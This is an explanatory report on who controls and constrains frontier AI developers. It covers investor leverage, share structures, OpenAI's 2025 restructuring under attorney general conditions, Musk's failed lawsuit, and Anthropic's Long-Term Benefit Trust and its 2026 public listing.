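# The contest over who governs frontier AI companies, and what is at stake

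## The companies, who controls them and what can constrain them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Five American companies recur in the disputes over who may govern this work. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own models, and so does SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. No single body has authority over everything these companies do, but courts, legislatures, agencies, investors, rivals and voters each have some power over them. The companies, in turn, spend money to influence the people who write the rules.

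### Why outside money matters

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which a developer has to reserve years before it knows what its models will earn. Google and Meta can pay for much of this out of advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic started with no such business and had to find investors. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. That sale, its initial public offering (IPO), raised another $81.3 billion in November, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

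Anthropic has not spent much of this. According to Mowshowitz, it still has $131 billion on hand and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. It needs capital mostly for payments it has promised to make later. Lichtenberg (2026), the business editor of Fortune, reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that it owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Estimates of the total vary widely. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because the two estimates include different contracts.

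Investors who put up such sums normally expect votes in return. Anthropic's founders gave their largest backers non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of the company, cannot vote on its directors. But both have other kinds of leverage, because they rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell competing ones. Between January and September 2026 about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic tells investors that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared. Competition among Anthropic's suppliers probably limits what any one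 of them can demand. But Anthropic has at least $231 billion in fixed bills to two of them, so it cannot easily stop selling, whatever its charter says about its mission.

Investors can also limit a company by declining to fund it. In September 2026 OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. In December, after investors had shown less interest than it had hoped, it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

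### Who controls the five companies

Control of the five companies stood roughly as follows at the start of December 2026. The shareholding figures for OpenAI are from October 2025, and those for SpaceX are from just before its listing.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Largest holders | Listed or private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation with a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | Microsoft about 27%, the Foundation 26%; employees and other investors 47% | Private |
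| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | A trust elects the majority; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other seats | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, both without votes | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| Google (parent company: Alphabet) | Ordinary business corporation | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of votes | Index-fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock; Page and Brin | Nasdaq |
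| Meta | Ordinary business corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes | Zuckerberg; index-fund managers | Nasdaq |
| SpaceX (owner of the former xAI) | Ordinary business corporation | Musk, through shares with ten votes each | Musk, about 42% | Nasdaq, since June 2026 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies controlled by a charity. Its chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would remain in control after the company reorganised, with equity then worth about $130 billion. The American Bazaar reported how the shares were divided at the time, but the percentages have probably changed since. Taylor's announcement promised the Foundation extra shares once the company reached a valuation milestone, and OpenAI's valuation had risen from about $500 billion to $852 billion by the time it filed confidentially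 for an IPO in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has scrutinised the reorganisation, points out that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that it shares the right to remove them, which limits its power over the board.

OpenAI has put off a public listing, which would bring in new owners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given the safety work ahead, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). The listing is now expected in the first half of 2027.

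Elon Musk controls SpaceX. He held 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 12.3% of the ordinary Class A shares, investingLive (2026) reported from the company's May filing. Together these gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fund overseers who objected to the arrangement put his share at 79% of the votes on 42% of the equity, Fortune (2026) reported. The difference hardly matters, because only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. SpaceX's *S-1/A* states that he can elect a majority of the board through those shares alone. The AI business came under this arrangement on 2 February 2026, when SpaceX absorbed xAI's parent company, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026).

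Insiders can outvote public shareholders at all four listed companies, so a stock-market listing does not put the public in charge. Anthropic's founders can do so through a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, and the company warns buyers that they will generally have no effect on the outcome of any vote. Multiple share classes are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had them, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that appear in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Large investors have fought such structures for years, arguing that people who carry the financial risk should have the votes. Defenders can point to Ritter's finding that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks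 by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, though returns have little bearing on whether founders will handle a dangerous technology well.

### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form governed by the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC is a for-profit company and can sell shares like any other, but its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

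The duty is loose. Directors satisfy it if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision, and avoid choices that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If they have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, and Delaware allows companies to excuse directors from paying damages for most breaches that are neither.

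Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need enough stock. At a private company the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them. At a listed company they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. With companies this large the two thresholds are worlds apart:

- At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% comes to about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft hold that much. Most other owners would have to band together.
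- At Anthropic, $2 million has been enough since the listing. At the offering price of $83 that is about 24,100 shares, well within reach of a pension fund or a rich individual. Before the listing the bar was 2% of the whole company, or roughly $30 billion at the valuation of $1.5 trillion that the IPO set.

These plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, such as having owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision. But going public exposed Anthropic's board to a kind of lawsuit that almost nobody could bring before.

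Members of the public cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for giving humanity too little weight. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and people without shares don't meet the ownership requirement for such a suit. Someone injured by an AI model may still sue over the injury under ordinary law. A PBC must report its assessment of its public benefit to stockholders at least every two years, but it must report to the public only if its charter or bylaws require it.

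Public benefit corporation status therefore protects directors who give up profit for safety from shareholders who would call that a breach of duty, but it does little to push unwilling directors to do the same. Whether directors use this protection depends on who picks them, so the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust probably matter more than the corporate form itself.

### Constraints from outside

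Outsiders can use several kinds of law to try to limit what a frontier developer does. These laws differ mainly in who can invoke them and which companies they cover.

- Charity law applies where there is a charity. A state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can act when a charity's directors misuse its assets or abandon its purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used this authority to obtain conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. They have no comparable nonprofit parent to work through at the other four companies.
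- State statutes can regulate developers directly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model causes mass death or very large damage. Each law sets its own threshold.
- Federal statutes cover the whole country, but Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models. Older laws on securities, competition and consumer protection still apply.
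- Executive orders are a president's instructions to federal agencies. They change how agencies use powers and money they already have. The largest of these levers is procurement: the government can attach terms to what it buys, or shut a company out through a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security.
- Export controls restrict foreign persons' access to a technology. They can cover chips, and the government can also direct them at an AI model.
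- Private lawsuits come from authors, injured users' families, rivals, investors and advocacy groups. Courts decide them slowly and one dispute at a time, but a plaintiff needs no official's approval to begin.
- Foreign law binds companies that want foreign customers. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based.

A voluntary commitment, a company's promise to a government with no legal penalty for breaking it, is weaker than any of these. It can still matter when officials have other ways to punish a company that breaks its promise.

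### Preemption, lobbying and super PACs

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called federal preemption. Congress can set a national minimum and let states add to it, or bar states from regulating a subject altogether, even if it puts little in place of their laws. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, because the order needs a statute or other legal authority behind it. Supporters of preemption argue that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty different ones, and that AI models cross state lines anyway. Opponents say a weak federal law could override the only binding safety rules that exist.

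Companies try to influence these choices by lobbying officials, often through paid specialists. Lobbying is legal, and federal law requires regular public reports of spending above certain amounts. Companies can also spend on elections. They may not give corporate money directly to candidates for federal office, but they may give it to a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor may be an organisation that keeps its own backers secret.

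Company structure, lobbying and regulation plausibly affect one another. A company's structure affects what it lobbies for. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow development alone, because the whole industry would have to slow down together. A company with rivals and outside shareholders has an obvious reason to want limits that bind everyone. But if companies under similar founder control lobby for opposite things, the founders' views or the business model explain more of their lobbying than the legal form does.

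Lobbying in turn affects which rules pass, though this link is the hardest to establish, because bills fail for many reasons and donors often back candidates who would have won without them. Rules also affect which structures survive. A nonprofit still controls OpenAI partly because two attorneys general had the authority to insist on conditions. Delaware's legislature could make Anthropic's board much harder to sue, or easier, by changing the $2 million threshold.

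## OpenAI's restructuring: the attorneys general and the Musk lawsuit

OpenAI began as a charity and is now a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, still controlled by a charity. Between 2024 and 2026, two state attorneys general and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, tried to influence that change. The attorneys general negotiated binding conditions with the company. Musk sued and lost because he had waited too long, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose.

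### From charity to capped-profit company

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

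Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donations on that scale could not pay for ever larger models, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that took investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly and reserved the right to govern AGI if OpenAI built it. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

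In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make employees stay. The 2025 terms call for some caution because they rest largely on the same power to appoint and dismiss.

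### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run all the commercial operations, while the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and spend its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors who could supply the money it now needed wanted ordinary shares in an ordinary structure. SoftBank, its largest new investor, later reserved the right to cut its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

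The attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court to stop the restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of a conversion first came out, and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. Rob Bonta of California had authority because state law lets his office supervise any charity that does business or holds assets there, even one incorporated in another state. Both also had a stake in the outcome. Their authority is over charities, so they would have had almost no say over the company if the nonprofit did not control it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) makes this point in its comparison of the old, proposed and final structures.

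On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI similarly said it had decided after talks with both offices and after hearing from civic leaders. Former employees, advocacy groups and Musk were also pressing OpenAI in public at the time, and nobody can say how much each contributed. But the attorneys general probably mattered most, because only they had clear authority to challenge the deal on the public's behalf, and both OpenAI and the Delaware department credit them.

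The two offices then spent five more months negotiating the details. Bonta's office dated its agreement 27 October 2025, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, an exchange of old ownership rights for new shares. The changes look like this:

| | Structure of 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
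| Who runs the business | The nonprofit | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's role once AGI exists | Governs it | None | Appointments and safety approvals only |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Broad, through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit and the written conditions |
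| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | A reported $30 billion, roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

### Who appoints and removes the directors

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions OpenAI accepted in return for Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring. Delaware's conditions are largely the same. Both leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with the sole power to appoint the public benefit corporation's directors. Shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

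In October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the shares, so opponents needed about 90% of the rest to reach two-thirds, which was impossible without Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. If new share issues cut its stake to 10%, opponents would need about 74% of the other shares.

A bigger weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. At the time of the restructuring, every director but one sat on both. The conditions required a second nonprofit-only director within a year (by late October 2026) and annual training for directors who sit on both boards. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training. An attorney general can check that the separate directors exist and that the training happens, but can hardly check whose interests a director has in mind when voting.

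The appointment power can serve the mission or entrench management. If most of the directors are loyal to the business, it mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover. Musk had just led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets.

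### Whose interests count, and who can stop a release

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally balance profit against the public benefit. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is the most unusual term in the deal, and OpenAI had to write it into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

The memorandum says that "safety and security issues" include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but it does not otherwise define the phrase. The phrase clearly covers releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it might not cover the pace of training or the budget for safety research. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission could also conflict.

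The rule also restricts only directors' reasons for a decision, so a director who sincerely believes that humanity is safer if OpenAI reaches AGI first can approve a risky release without breaking the rule. An attorney general would have to show that money was the real motive, which is hard without good records. Not For Private Gain recommends that the attorneys general insist that the committee write down its reasoning at the time of each important decision.

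The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives the same information as its directors.

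On paper this is a veto over the company's main products, but there are limits to it:

- The committee's full powers are in a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. The contract only has to match "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so outsiders cannot tell exactly what it covers.
- OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. It does not need his consent.
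- Neither attorney general can order the committee to block a model. They could sue if its members approved a dangerous one for commercial reasons, probably after the release.
- The members are part-time directors overseeing thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain argues that without full-time staff and outside experts the committee could become a rubber stamp.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

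The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the PBC's control or mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only once the notice contains all the material facts. Bonta can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. He cannot veto it, but three weeks is long enough to ask a court for an order. A sale of shares to the public requires notice only if it also changes control or reduces the nonprofit's special rights.

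Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, and the PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit is entitled to free use of the PBC's research, models and staff where it reasonably needs them, and its board decides any disagreement between the two over what is reasonable.

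The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under it. It sets no fines, so an attorney general who found a breach would have to ask the court for a remedy. Members of the public are not parties to it and presumably cannot sue under it. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, so his office could reopen the matter if the company left out something important. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

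One condition, that the PBC use the OpenAI Charter to carry out its mission, is weaker than it looks. The charter is a statement of principles that commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation, so according to Not For Private Gain, it does not legally bind the company. OpenAI also has a strong commercial incentive to conclude that no rival qualifies.

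### The stakes of the Foundation and Microsoft

The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which are separate from the 26% stake that gives it wealth. It could sell most of its ordinary shares and still appoint the board. It could also give up the Class N shares, a decision the memorandum leaves to the nonprofit's own directors.

It is hard to say whether 26% was a fair price. The nonprofit had held only about 2% of the old company's equity, according to a 2023 report, but it also owned all the profit above the caps. That right would be worth little if OpenAI became a moderate success, and an enormous amount if AGI transformed the economy. OpenAI never disclosed the details of its later caps, so outsiders cannot work out how much the nonprofit gave up. Jennings had Moelis analyse the transaction, and Bonta's agreement relies on the exchange being financially fair or reasonable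 to the nonprofit.

As partial compensation, the Foundation received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From a starting value of about $500 billion, they would have to reach roughly $5 trillion, growing about 17% a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would receive. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for speed, when its safety committee is supposed to be able to say no. The concern seems reasonable, although the Foundation's 26% stake already creates much the same incentive.

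Microsoft's 27% stake lets it vote on removing directors but not appoint them, and much of its influence has come from contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 deal, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, but its wider licence no longer excludes AGI. Under the old exclusion, if OpenAI had built AGI, the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialise it.

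### How the critics and OpenAI judged the result

Not For Private Gain is a coalition whose statement carries the names of former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and staff from the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had won and called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal. It still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, mostly because the nonprofit lost direct management of the business, the right to govern AGI and its claim on profits above the caps.

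Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the attorneys general to reject the restructuring. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent when the nonprofit's proposed stake was $100 billion, it argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit enterprise since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal control. A larger stake does not answer this objection, since a nonprofit can be passive however much money it has.

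OpenAI replied that the nonprofit remained in control and would now have the money to pursue its mission. The company said the Foundation's shares and warrant put it in a position to become the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. The Foundation announced $25 billion of spending on health and on technical defences against AI risks, but gave no timetable. The company has a point about timing, because the old structure would have paid the nonprofit mainly if OpenAI's profits passed the caps.

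Much of the disagreement depends on the baseline. Compared with the December 2024 plan, the attorneys general won a great deal. Compared with the structure of 2019, the nonprofit lost direct control and an uncapped claim on the largest profits. I think the second comparison flatters the old structure somewhat, because

 the board's one serious attempt to use its direct control, in November 2023, collapsed within days.

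OpenAI had some bargaining power because it is a large California employer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators blocked the restructuring, and OpenAI denied having any plans to leave. After the deal, Altman wrote on X that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, tax revenue and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California's economy, which have no obvious relevance to an agreement about charitable assets. OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in the state, but only as far as its directors' duties allow, and it can move after giving 21 days' notice. The memorandum suggests that the company's presence in California was part of the negotiations, but nothing in it shows that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms in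 exchange.

### The subpoenas to advocacy groups

While the attorneys general were reviewing the plan, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It issued the subpoenas through Musk's lawsuit, in which it had countersued in April 2025, accusing him of trying to slow down a competitor.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and one of the people behind Not For Private Gain's statement, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home at dinner time. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about the state's AI safety bill, SB 53. He accused the company of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked him for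 a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. He said Musk did not fund the group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had chosen to file a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who funded Encode's work and whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation, said that deputies often serve legal papers as a side job, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

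Kwon's explanation is fairly convincing for a question about Encode's funding, since a group that takes a side in a lawsuit can expect questions about its backers. It is much less convincing for requests for messages with legislators about a state bill or a list of a watchdog's press contacts. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said OpenAI did not pursue the matter. But a small group has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer even an abandoned subpoena, and OpenAI could afford to send many.

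### Musk's claims

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. He also asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status, which would have let him sue on the public's behalf. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so Musk had to rely on his own rights as a donor. This mattered because California law gives the attorney general ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, while Musk had only three.

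The jury considered two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A breach of charitable trust occurs when someone accepts property for a charitable purpose and then uses it for something else. Musk had to show that his exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust and that the two men later violated it. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023.

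Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, undo the for-profit structure and order the defendants to pay $150 billion to charity (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. A win for Musk could have dismantled the structure that the attorneys general had just spent a year negotiating.

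The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity" and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. He questioned Brockman, OpenAI's president and a large political donor, about an early journal entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Molo also repeatedly brought up Altman's dismissal in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Molo said in closing that the defendants could not win if jurors did not trust Altman.

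OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said Musk had taken part in many discussions about a for-profit arm before he left the board, and that no document or other witness supported his account. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla, his car company. He sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI.

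### Why the merits were never decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Whether he had sued in time was the first question on their verdict form, so they did not have to choose between the competing accounts. The form contains answers only to questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder (2026).

Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the breach. Because he sued in August 2024, that date could be no earlier than August 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023, which he said removed the caps on profits. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's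 allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial because the two sides disagreed about facts.

The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Gonzalez Rogers, who had to decide the claims herself. She adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She had already begun hearing evidence about remedies, and Musk's damages expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted with news of the verdict.

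Both sides then exaggerated somewhat. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said the decision was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". The jury did reject Musk's account of when the time limit for suing began to run, which was a factual question, but it made no finding on whether OpenAI held his money in trust or misused it. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and wrote that Altman and Brockman had beyond question stolen a charity, which the jury did not find either.

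The verdict also does not change the attorneys general's powers. They were not parties to the lawsuit, and California's memorandum states that it does not affect anyone's rights in other litigation. If either office concluded that OpenAI had broken the 2025 conditions, the deadline that defeated Musk would not prevent it from acting.

### The appeal and the stock-market listing

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the case would otherwise set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported this finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot". Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said in Syracuse University College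 of Law's *He Took Too Long* that such appeals very rarely succeed, since the rule is usually clear.

News outlets had reported no appeal ruling by early December 2026. One possible reason is that part of the case may still be open. The court had set aside Musk's antitrust claims for a possible second phase, and a losing party can usually appeal only after the trial court has resolved every claim. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought that weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would not make those claims easier to prove.

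The verdict removed the largest legal threat to an OpenAI stock-market listing. On the day the recapitalisation closed, Altman had called a listing "the most likely path", given how much capital the company would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially to go public (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

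The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) presents the later postponement to 2027 as a decision to put safety first. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) also reports that market conditions were not the cause. The weak investor interest that EconoTimes described in December may also have contributed, but outsiders have no good way to tell how much.

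A listing alone would leave the Foundation in control, because its Class N shares would still let it appoint the board. It would bring in many new shareholders with a vote on removing directors, and it would make the board easier to sue, as Anthropic's listing did. But OpenAI's directors would still have to ignore those shareholders' financial interests on safety and security, and the company would have to explain that to everyone buying shares in the offering.

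## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its move to public markets

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a single share and has no claim on Anthropic's profits, picks most of the company's board, whereas a charity chooses OpenAI's directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders, board and existing shareholders settled the terms among themselves. No attorney general could bargain over those terms because Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent.

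### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, at the end of a private funding round. It amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold and which lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. The number of those directors would rise gradually, based on the passage of time and the amount of money Anthropic raised, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

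The trust can now fill four of the seven board seats. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But by 7 October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The three remaining trust appointees were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

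The trust itself has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which keeps investors from choosing them but also means that nobody outside can easily replace a weak one. In October there were four trustees and a vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June 2026.
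- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the whole arrangement.

In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four has made a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may not matter much for choosing directors, but it matters more for the trust's other job, which Anthropic gets to define and which includes advising the board and management on the risks of advanced AI.

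### Who can override the trustees

Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required share rises as the trust gains power. That description gave no percentages. loops found no such mechanism in the charter that applied before the listing. Under that charter, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. The mechanism is presumably in the trust agreement instead, which Anthropic had not published.

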